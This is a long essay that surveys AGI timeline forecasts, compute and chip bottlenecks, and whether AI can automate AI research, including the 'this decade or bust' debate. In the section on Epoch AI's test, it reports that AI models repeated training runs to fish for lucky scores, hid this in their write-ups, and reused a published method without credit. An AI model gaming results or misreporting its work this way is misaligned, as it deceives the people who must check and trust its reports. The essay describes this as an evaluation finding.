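Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the data centre capacity they make possible costs about $50 billion. Todd suggests that if ASML were holding back trillions of dollars of AI revenue, somebody might find a way round the bottleneck. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on new plant and equipment in the last five years, so AI revenue could pay for a large increase in that spending.

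Dwarkesh Patel pressed the same point in the later interview. He estimated that $6 billion invested in a chip factory yields a gigawatt of chips every year and that each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, so the investment would bring in more than $1 trillion over five years. He found it hard to believe that nobody would pay for more mirrors, the component that limits ASML's output.

Dylan Patel agreed that the supply would expand eventually, but not soon. Each machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors and related optics, which Carl Zeiss makes with probably fewer than a thousand specialists. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers, and most of them don't believe the forecasts for AI. Giving Zeiss $10 billion would help, but someone would have to do the same for every other supplier, and he didn't expect that to happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028. He said that early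 in 2026 Zeiss had not planned to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but that a few months later it accepted that it should.

If he is right, lithography would delay growth but not cap it permanently, because suppliers convinced in 2029 could deliver many more machines a few years later. The spending limit in Aschenbrenner's version still applies, and it is harder to overcome because it depends on the size of the economy. Dylan Patel estimates that adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion at current prices, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion including the power plants and buildings for later years. The top of that range is close to a tenth of the world economy. He expects additions to reach about 100 gigawatts in 2029, so money and machines could both become scarce at about the same time.

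Todd considers power a smaller obstacle in his revision, because electricity makes up so little of the cost of running AI that companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it.

### The supply of researchers

The argument depends on better algorithms as well as more compute. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires ever more research. As evidence that research is growing, Todd notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period, and that the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years.

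OpenAI's workforce can't keep growing this fast for long. Another two increases of the same size would give the company 300,000 employees in about 2033. But many employees sell products or run the business, and Todd admits it is hard to count the people who make AI more capable. He thinks their number may need to double every one to three years to sustain progress. That range is so wide that his date for the slowdown, the early 2030s, is mostly a judgement.

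A chip shortage would worsen the shortage of researchers, because researchers with plenty of compute can search for better algorithms by brute force.

### Can AI do the research instead?

Algorithmic progress need not slow if AI can replace researchers before companies run out of them. In 2025 Todd suggested that once AI makes a research team more than twice as productive, the effect is like doubling the number of researchers, and that this might start a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the work on still better AI. He now thinks such a loop could compress three to five years of progress into less than one.

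The AI companies report large gains. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's employees reported in surveys a 1.25-fold speed-up in coding and, seven months later, a fourfold one. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens OpenAI's researchers generate more than doubled with GPT-5.6. It also reports Anthropic's claim that people make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major component of AI research.

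Most of these figures come from companies that benefit when the figures look impressive, and none of them measures research results. Token counts measure how much AI is used, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI makes coders at AI companies about twice as productive, which is half the multiple that Anthropic's staff reported.

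Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it seems to. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $u$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}.$$

Todd gives the example of software engineers who spend half their time coding. Making their coding ten times faster makes them about 1.8 times as productive overall. By the same formula, a fourfold speed-up gives 1.6 and a 20-fold one gives 1.9. No speed-up in coding alone would reach Todd's threshold of two. With Anthropic's fourfold figure, a team would reach the threshold only if coding were at least two thirds of its work. Otherwise AI has to take over other parts of research, such as choosing questions, designing experiments and recognising when an idea has failed.

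Two tests in 2026 examined those parts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time.

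Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after a correction for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model made this clear in its write-up, so a human would have to check everything they produce, which would take back some of the time saved.

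Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with good ideas and making a known idea work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less clearly defined task. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time, to write a paper of their own. The original authors then graded the results as conference submissions.

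The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course again. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting the paper in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished early with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

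The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. In Epoch AI's test, the models had to match a method that had already proved successful, and most ideas that human researchers try don't succeed either. AI also does much better on research tasks with a score to improve, and agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models.

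The tests show that AI couldn't run a good research project alone in mid-2026, but not what it will be able to do by the early 2030s, when Todd expects the supply of researchers to run short. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and note that recent models score far better than they would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reach a similar conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

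Even capable AI systems doing research would need chips to run experiments. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the leading AI companies use about half of their compute for research experiments, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for serving customers. Companies could move the customers' share to research only once, and they would lose revenue. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while compute grew by 50% a year, most of them would be waiting to run experiments.

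### Messy, long tasks

Todd thinks the best case against AGI by 2030 is that AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, such as much of mathematics and coding, but could stay poor at less defined work. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a computer or a person can check quickly, and much professional work doesn't have them. A software engineer, for example, has to find out what to build, coordinate with colleagues and understand a huge body of existing code, and may not know for months whether a decision was right. Developers may be unable to train AI well for such work, or AI may start from such a low level that four more years of progress won't be enough.

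This objection also gives a reason to doubt that spending will keep growing. Once AI has automated the checkable tasks that people do on computers, its revenue stops growing. Free models catch up with the best paid ones and reduce profits. Companies then have less reason to invest, and progress slows. This slowdown would come from weak demand, and it could begin while ASML still has machines to sell.

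80,000 Hours (2025) made a similar point in a newsletter. It said AI could already diagnose patients accurately but couldn't guide a patient through six months of treatment and adjust to changing needs. It also said that financial markets and governments weren't behaving as if AGI were near.

Todd's main reply is that AI is also improving at messy tasks, from a lower starting point. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In September 2026, the best models could complete tasks of over 16 hours half of the time and tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. The length has doubled every four months since 2024. At that pace, the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time would grow from three hours to a month in the second half of 2028 and to a year by about the end of 2029.

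He also argues that agents can become much more useful when their reliability improves. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

But METR's tasks come from coding, AI research and cybersecurity, where AI is strongest. METR has found similar rates of improvement on its messier tasks and in some other fields, which supports Todd, though even those tasks are tidier than most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings, much as the agents did in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

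Todd's colleague Rob Wiblin regards the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses how quickly opinions on this question can change. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

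Todd expects people to overcome most of these obstacles eventually, but he accepts that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s. Most of that delay would come after growth slows, when, he estimates, progress that now takes two years could take five to seven.

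## Two essays of mid-2025: Vladimir Nesov and Dwarkesh Patel on progress after the fast growth ends

In mid-2025, two other writers described a harsher slow period than Todd, whose figures are fairly mild. Vladimir Nesov, who posts about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculated that training compute might take more than twenty years to repeat six years of growth. A month later, Dwarkesh Patel wrote on his podcast's website that the yearly chance of AGI "craters" after 2030.

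### Why repeating this decade could take until 2050

Nesov published *Slowdown After 2028* at about the start of May 2025. He measured growth by the computing system behind the leading model of each period, and extended the trend to 2028:

| Year | Chips | Calculations per second | Cost of the system | Training run it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
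| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The first row is for GPT-4, and the 2026 row is for OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas. Speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from spending, which rises about 2.35-fold a year. The rest comes from a dollar buying about 1.4 times as much computation each year.

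Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible". On the same trend, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stops growing, only the 1.4-fold yearly fall in the price of computation remains. Six years of growth at the old rate equal more than 22 at the new one:

$$3.55^{6} \approx 2{,}000 \approx 1.4^{22.6}.$$

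Compute therefore grows 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then takes until about 2050 to grow that much again. The pace falls from 0.55 OOMs a year to 0.15. In a separate note, Nesov made the "this decade or bust" argument about AGI without using that phrase. He wrote that growth would slow from some point between 2027 and 2029, and that AI would then be less likely to become transformative in any given year.

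After the second 2,000-fold increase, a training run would use about 10³² FLOP, the centre of Barnett's estimate of what transformative AI requires with 2023 algorithms. So even on this pessimistic path, training compute would reach a common guess at the requirement by mid-century.

The calculation leaves out better algorithms. If algorithmic progress kept tripling effective compute every year while hardware growth slowed, six years of recent growth would take about ten years to repeat instead of 22. Nesov thinks most algorithmic gains don't multiply like this. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, he compares them to a farm that grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, but whose total fruit harvest hasn't grown a thousandfold. Many improvements likewise help only with the models of their time.

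A reader replied that most of the well-known improvements, such as the transformer, still work at larger scales. The earlier evidence on algorithms supports this, because the move to the transformer accounted for most of the measured gain. But such moves are rare, and counting on a tripling every year for two decades would be risky.

### Scarce text and the limits of reasoning training

Nesov had two more reasons to expect a long slow period. One was that companies would run out of training text, and sooner with sparse ("mixture of experts") models. Such a model can match an ordinary one with a third to a sixth of the compute, but it needs just as much text. A company that spends its whole compute budget on a sparse model therefore needs far more text than it would for an ordinary one.

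His ratio of 240 tokens per parameter comes from two measurements. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, an ordinary model. A later study found that a network that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token needs about six times as many tokens per parameter in use. At this ratio, the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run of 2028 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both from spring 2025, had used 36 trillion and 40 trillion. A developer could collect 100 trillion tokens and train on them 14 times, but Nesov doubted that this would work well. He concluded that the second 2,000-fold increase would improve models less than the first.

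The other reason concerns reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. Nesov suspected that it mostly draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. In one earlier experiment, just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning brought ordinary models close to models trained with the full method.

A second experiment, by Yue and colleagues, let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reasoning-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The more training the models had, the fewer attempts the original models needed to overtake them. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones. If that holds generally, reasoning training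 can't make up for a slowdown in pretraining.

One reader pointed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, which solved 86.6% of a test with 1,024 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Nesov answered that this shows little without the original model's score on the same number of attempts. Another reader suggested a way around the limit even if Nesov was right. A company could use the more reliable model to write training data for a new base model, apply reasoning training to the new model, and repeat the cycle. This should work best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can reject wrong answers.

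Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028, but he seems to have changed his mind well before then. In a later note he took gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad as proof that the method can produce superhuman ability in the narrow skills it targets. The mathematical results of 2026 are even stronger evidence. He now emphasises that the method is limited in breadth, because people have to choose the skills and build the exercises. He calculates that a gigawatt of computing capacity could work through about a billion exercises in three months, far more than people could write by hand, so he expects AI to start writing them.

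### Readers move the date to 2045

The discussion under the post changed its main number. One reader estimated the growth of compute from chip supply instead of spending, by multiplying three yearly gains: faster chips (1.35), more AI chips (1.65) and a larger share of them in one training run (1.5). This gives about 3.3, close to Nesov's figure. The last two gains can't continue indefinitely, since AI can take over other industries' chip production only once and the share used in one run can't exceed 100%. In the long term, the reader expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip speed 1.2-fold, so compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year.

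The reader suspected that Nesov's lower figure of 1.4 ignored Nvidia's profit margins, which would shrink in a slump and make chips cheaper. Nesov calculated that eliminating the margins would save less than three of the 22 years. If margins fell quickly, the extra compute would also arrive before 2030 and make later growth look slower by comparison.

He accepted that spending wouldn't stay flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the big technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. With a similar rise, a company could afford an $840 billion system in 2050. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045, and the two agreed on average growth of roughly 1.55-fold a year. Nesov expected growth to vary widely around that average, with a crash in the early 2030s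 and then a recovery from a lower level.

Another objection, in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, suggests that progress could slow even more. Chips improve because companies keep increasing their research spending. If sales of AI chips stop growing, that spending might stop growing too, and the 1.4-fold yearly gain could fall towards zero. Nesov replied that the gain was only a reference point, which had held for decades although nobody could ever say in advance what would sustain it. He agreed that the slowdown would be deeper without it.

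A reader who accepted the compute forecast expected progress to slow visibly only around 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn to use a larger system and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they have. The reader guessed that if new compute and hiring stopped completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The yearly chance of AGI would then stay high for a couple of years after compute slows.

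All of these numbers assume that AI doesn't become a huge commercial success, an outcome Nesov said he didn't particularly expect. When a reader asked how much revenue would be enough, he suggested about $100 billion a year as the natural level for a company whose product is mildly useful to everyone. Much higher revenue would have to come out of the world's wages. The leading AI companies together have now reached $100 billion a year. His slow scenario is still possible, but a lack of money looks much less likely to end the growth in 2028 than it did when he wrote.

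### Nesov's forecast in 2026

Nesov (2026), in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, gave new estimates of the largest pretraining runs:

| Year of the model | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 2026 figure is a third of what Nesov had projected a year earlier, even though he now assumes a faster number format. Growth is nearly fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. In his notes he dates the big slowdown to 2032 or later, but by these figures pretraining slows about when his original post said it would.

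His reason is different, however. In 2025 he told the reader who offered the supply estimate that a company's share of world chip production was not a meaningful number, but he now starts from world supply himself. He infers from SemiAnalysis figures that the world will add a steady 40 to 50 gigawatts of AI capacity a year from 2027 to 2030, and he assigns each leading company a share. Dylan Patel's own forecasts are much higher and roughly double between 2027 and 2029. If those are right, Nesov predicts the slowdown too early.

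The shortage of text now makes larger training runs less efficient rather than impossible. Nesov assumes 200 trillion usable tokens, a fifteenth of what the 2031 run would ideally have. Its developers can make up the difference by training a model four times larger than would be ideal and repeating the text about four times.

He also expects growth in model size to slow gradually. The largest practical models had about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. He expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. The first increase took Anthropic from its Sonnet models to Fable, and he thinks each later one might bring a similar improvement.

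Nesov no longer seems to expect much of a bust after the slowdown. He thinks AI may start building its own successors in 2027 or 2028 by routine engineering, without new ideas. That alone would be too slow for a sudden leap, but it could make very fast industrial growth possible in the late 2030s and superintelligence very likely within another five to ten years. He considers another route more likely, in which someone finds a way for models to learn new skills quickly while in use. He thinks this wouldn't need more compute than companies had in 2026, though more compute allows more experiments and so raises the chance of finding such a method. A forecaster who agrees would expect the yearly probability of AGI to fall much less than compute growth does.

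### Patel's essay of June 2025

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) considered the main obstacle to be the lack of what he calls continual learning, the ability that Nesov thinks might be one discovery away. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor starts out worse at some of this but gets better every week, while a model doesn't retain corrections after the session ends.

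Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No student would learn to play from instructions alone. He thought that if AI stopped improving in mid-2025, it would replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs, however widely companies used it.

He then gave two dates at which he would accept an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do a small company's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He compared AI's use of computers in 2025 to GPT-2's use of language, and GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. Progress might be harder this time because there is no large stock of recorded computer use to train on, and because an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can check whether it succeeded.

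Patel's second date was 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human would. He expected the effects to be enormous, because copies of the same model could do every kind of job and pool what they learned.

At the end of his essay, Patel described AGI timelines as "very lognormal" and added, "It's either this decade or bust." He then qualified "bust" in brackets as a lower probability per year. He gave the familiar argument that training compute, which had grown over fourfold a year, cannot keep growing that fast past the decade because of limits on chips, power and the share of GDP spent on it. Progress must then come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have found the easy gains, at least within deep learning. He concluded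 that the yearly probability "craters", a stronger claim than his bracketed qualification.

### What "lognormal" means

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply together, whereas a bell curve comes from adding them. If $t$ is the number of years until AGI, the density is

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{t\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

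where $\mu$ sets the median, at $e^{\mu}$ years, and $\sigma$ sets the spread. The curve starts at zero, rises quickly to a peak at $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ years and has a long tail to the right. The peak always comes before the median.

Patel gave no spread, but his date for AI learning on the job, seven years from mid-2025, can serve as the median. If we set $\sigma = 1$ for illustration, the distribution peaks in early 2028, with a third of its probability before 2030 and a tenth after 2050.

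| Date | Chance per year, as seen from mid-2025 | Chance per year if it hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | 9% | 11% |
| End of 2029 | 8% | 12% |
| Mid-2032 | 6% | 11% |
| Mid-2035 | 4% | 10% |
| Mid-2040 | 2% | 9% |

The middle column has the shape Patel describes, an early peak and a long tail, but it declines smoothly through 2030. The last column barely changes, so someone who reached 2035 without AGI would give it nearly as high a chance of arriving in the next year as someone at the end of 2029. A lognormal distribution like this one accounts for the early peak but not the crater, which has to come from the separate claim about compute.

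### Can the even-odds date fall after the cut-off?

Patel's median date of 2032 comes two years after the probability is supposed to collapse. The two claims are consistent, because a median can fall well after the most likely year, but together they constrain the rest of the forecast.

Suppose the yearly chance is constant from June 2025 until the end of 2029 and then falls to a third of that. For the total to reach 50% by mid-2032, the chance of arrival before 2030 must be about 42%, or nine percentage points a year, followed by three points a year. That is possible in principle, but most of the essay argues against an early arrival, and Patel writes that he finds it hard to see how models could learn on the job within the next few years. If the chance is close to zero until the end of 2027, then 2028 and 2029 need about 18 points each before the yearly chance drops to six, and he gives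 no reason to expect such a spike.

Patel's argument for 2032 is that seven years is a long time, since GPT-1 had just appeared seven years earlier. The comparison assumes that the next seven years will be about as productive as the last. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it rises about 16,000-fold in seven years. If growth instead falls to Nesov's 1.4-fold a year after 2029, the rise from mid-2025 to mid-2032 is only about 1,200-fold. In orders of magnitude, that is nearly three quarters as much growth, so the comparison is weaker but still holds.

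The two parts of Patel's essay also give different accounts of what holds AI back. If AI needs a new method for continual learning, its arrival depends on research, and 2030 is a turning point only to the extent that research depends on growing compute. If more compute is enough, the complaint about continual learning matters less. Patel could reconcile the two accounts by arguing that discoveries come from large experiments and so become rarer when compute grows more slowly, but he says only that the easy discoveries will be gone.

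### How Patel's dates changed

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He defined AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought companies would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He predicted that in 2030 AI revenue would be in the hundreds of billions of dollars and knowledge work would still not be fully automated.

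That essay doesn't use the slogan, and its range of one or two decades from 2025 falls mostly in the 2030s and 2040s, when the slogan implies a low yearly chance of AGI. Patel had also rejected the usual exception, finding it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. AI companies were paying for specially made exercises to teach models skills such as using Excel, which he took as a sign that models couldn't learn such skills for themselves.

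In November 2026 he reversed this view. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months, after watching AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and considering what it meant for AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months, and then to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He cites an assessment by METR, which had spent three months inside Anthropic, as evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

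Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many other people revising their dates in response to METR's report, as well as many who remained sceptical. One sceptical reader asked Patel whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, since the reader did and saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that he still thinks models are less productive because they lack the ability to learn, and that it is wrong to imagine GPT-6 automating all white-collar work. But he no longer believes that models must learn like people before they can automate AI research.

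Like the slogan, his latest forecast puts superintelligence within the decade, but for a different reason. It depends on AI research being automated soon, and tests of this by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the models of mid-2026. If AI research proves hard to automate, his earlier arguments for a longer wait still apply.

### From "this decade or bust" to "2030 or Bust?"

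Aschenbrenner used the phrase in his June 2024 addendum. Patel interviewed him that month, in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode dated 4 June, and repeated the phrase almost word for word a year later without crediting him. Patel most likely got it from Aschenbrenner, though "or bust" is common enough that he could have come up with it himself.

On 7 August 2025, TheSequence used the phrase as the headline of a newsletter essay, *2030 or Bust?*. The essay calls the idea "controversial" in its introduction and mentions neither man. It suggests that continued growth in compute might produce AGI by about 2030, after which bottlenecks would force researchers to look for better algorithms.

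The deadline became stricter. Aschenbrenner had allowed five to ten years, or as late as 2034. Patel wrote of what happens after 2030, and the headline named 2030. The role of algorithms changed too. Aschenbrenner and Patel both expected algorithmic progress to get harder around the time growth in compute slows, so they expected a long wait. In the newsletter, better algorithms come next, so a reader could easily think 2030 marks a change of method instead of the start of a slow period.

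## What researchers and leaders at AI companies have said

In May 2025, the month before Patel published his essay, he interviewed the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas said that the "this decade or bust" section of Situational Awareness came out of one of his conversations with Aschenbrenner. The exchange leaves little doubt that Patel took the slogan from that section. Patel said "2030, or bust" later in the interview, nearly three months before the newsletter headline.

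The argument combines two claims, that AGI will probably come soon and that if it doesn't, it will probably take much longer. Douglas endorsed both. Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he published his addendum, and Todd and Patel write from outside the AI companies. The heads of those companies have made many public forecasts, but the best-known ones include only the claim that AGI will probably come soon.

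### Douglas and Bricken on the limits to growth

Douglas works on scaling up reinforcement learning. Trenton Bricken, the other guest, studies how models arrive at their answers. Patel asked them about the reasoning of two earlier guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expect AGI much later. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think AGI will arrive before growth in compute has to slow, and after that, as Patel put it, the yearly probability of its arrival "just goes down a bunch".

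Douglas agreed and called this a "bimodal distribution", one with two peaks. He said companies could increase training compute dramatically for the next couple of years, and that compute for reinforcement learning could grow even faster. OpenAI had used ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as it had for o1 a few months earlier.

The argument doesn't require two peaks in the probability of AGI over time. A slowdown in compute by itself produces one peak and a long tail. For there to be a second peak, something has to make AGI more likely again later, such as a new method, and Douglas didn't say what that would be.

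He also told Patel that a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined in five". An AI like that would come close to most definitions of AGI, so if he thought it nearly certain by May 2030, he can't have given the second peak much probability. Both guests expected most office work to be automated even if algorithms stopped improving. They reasoned that white-collar salaries are so large that companies would find it worthwhile to collect data on each job and train models on one task after another.

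Patel asked them why this should take years and not decades. He pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, had also looked general but was not close to AGI. Douglas answered that games suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because one player always wins and the system always gets a signal to learn from. On real tasks, he said, a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything, and language models were the first systems with enough knowledge of the world to do so.

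Patel then asked whether they would be in the "bust timeline" if there were no reasonably robust computer-using agents by May 2026. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised and would lengthen his timeline, but he wasn't sure he would call it a bust.

#### Chips for running AI

Douglas and Bricken discussed another limit, on compute for inference. Patel estimated that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips and would have 100 million by 2028, when the supply of silicon wafers would start to limit growth. If one H100 can do the thinking of one person, those 100 million chips would amount to 100 million AI workers. Douglas suggested that an H100 might instead produce 1,000 tokens a second, and Patel recalled a paper that put human thought at about ten. Each chip could then do the work of 100 people, and the same chips would amount to 10 billion workers.

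The estimates differ by a factor of 100, so the size of this constraint was very uncertain. Douglas still thought it "highly likely" that inference would be a severe bottleneck in 2027 and 2028. He expected companies to respond by making as many chips as they could, after a lag that would depend on events in Taiwan and on how strongly the people building chip factories believed in AGI. He thought these delays would be fairly short. Such a shortage would limit how many copies of a capable AI the world could run, and it would become severe only once AI was valuable enough for people to want that many.

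Bricken cited Dylan Patel's forecast that the United States would be about 34 gigawatts short of power. Douglas added that American electricity supply was flat while China's was climbing steeply. They concluded that the United States needed many more power plants, and discussed this in terms of which countries would benefit from AI. Neither said that a power shortage would delay AGI. Of the limits they discussed, only the one on training compute implies that AGI will come much later if it doesn't come by about 2030.

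### Near dates from company leaders

Since early 2025, the leaders of the main AI companies have been predicting AGI within a few years. 80,000 Hours collects many of their statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. A year later he said that "if the exponential continues", AI could be better than people at essentially everything in only a few years. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer".

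Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that AGI could come in as little as ten years, and a few months later that it was probably three to five years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon*. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

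| Speaker | Earlier forecast | Date it implies | Latest forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2–3 years (January 2025) | 2027–2028 | 1–2 years (June 2026) | 2027–2028 |
| Hassabis | As soon as 10 years (autumn 2024) | 2034 at the earliest | | |
| Hassabis | 3–5 years (January 2025) | 2028–2030 | 2–3 years (October 2026) | 2028–2029 |
| Legg | Late 2020s (about 2000) | Late 2020s | 65% before 2028 (November 2026) | By the end of 2027 |

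Hassabis brought his date forward by several years around the end of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Since then these three have hardly changed their dates, though AGI forecasters have a reputation for always placing it the same number of years away. Their forecasts will therefore be clearly right or wrong fairly soon. But the three don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a higher bar than Legg's "Minimal AGI".

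Sam Altman of OpenAI is harder to place in the table. In January 2025 he said he was confident that his company knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", and 3,000 days from then would be early 2033. In July 2026 he said, "We are, like, in the singularity now". The singularity usually means the start of runaway progress in AI, so this is closer to a claim that it has begun than to a forecast.

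#### What "near the end of the exponential" meant

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential", which became the title of the interview. The remark sounds like the second half of the argument, and a reader who sees only the title might think Amodei expected growth to run out.

He meant that AI was close to the top of the range of human ability. He said models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student, and were starting to do the work of PhDs and professionals. He said the next step would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a very large number of AI systems as able as the best experts. He complained that the public hadn't noticed how near this was.

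Amodei gave a 90% chance that it would happen within ten years. He assigned about 5% to a long delay from shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and another 5% to the possibility that AI never quite masters work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He gave no separate probability for a slowdown in compute around 2030. 80,000 Hours gives 30% to outcomes other than its fast and medium scenarios, including its long scenario.

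Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year since 2023, couldn't keep growing that fast forever because "the GDP is only so large". He was describing a limit on how quickly customers would adopt AI, which he treats as a second exponential that follows the growth in what AI can do.

Two of Amodei's forecasts in 2026 are conditional, either on the exponential trend continuing or on the scaling laws holding. In those passages he doesn't discuss what happens if these conditions fail, which is largely what the "this decade or bust" argument is about.

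### Sutskever's age of research

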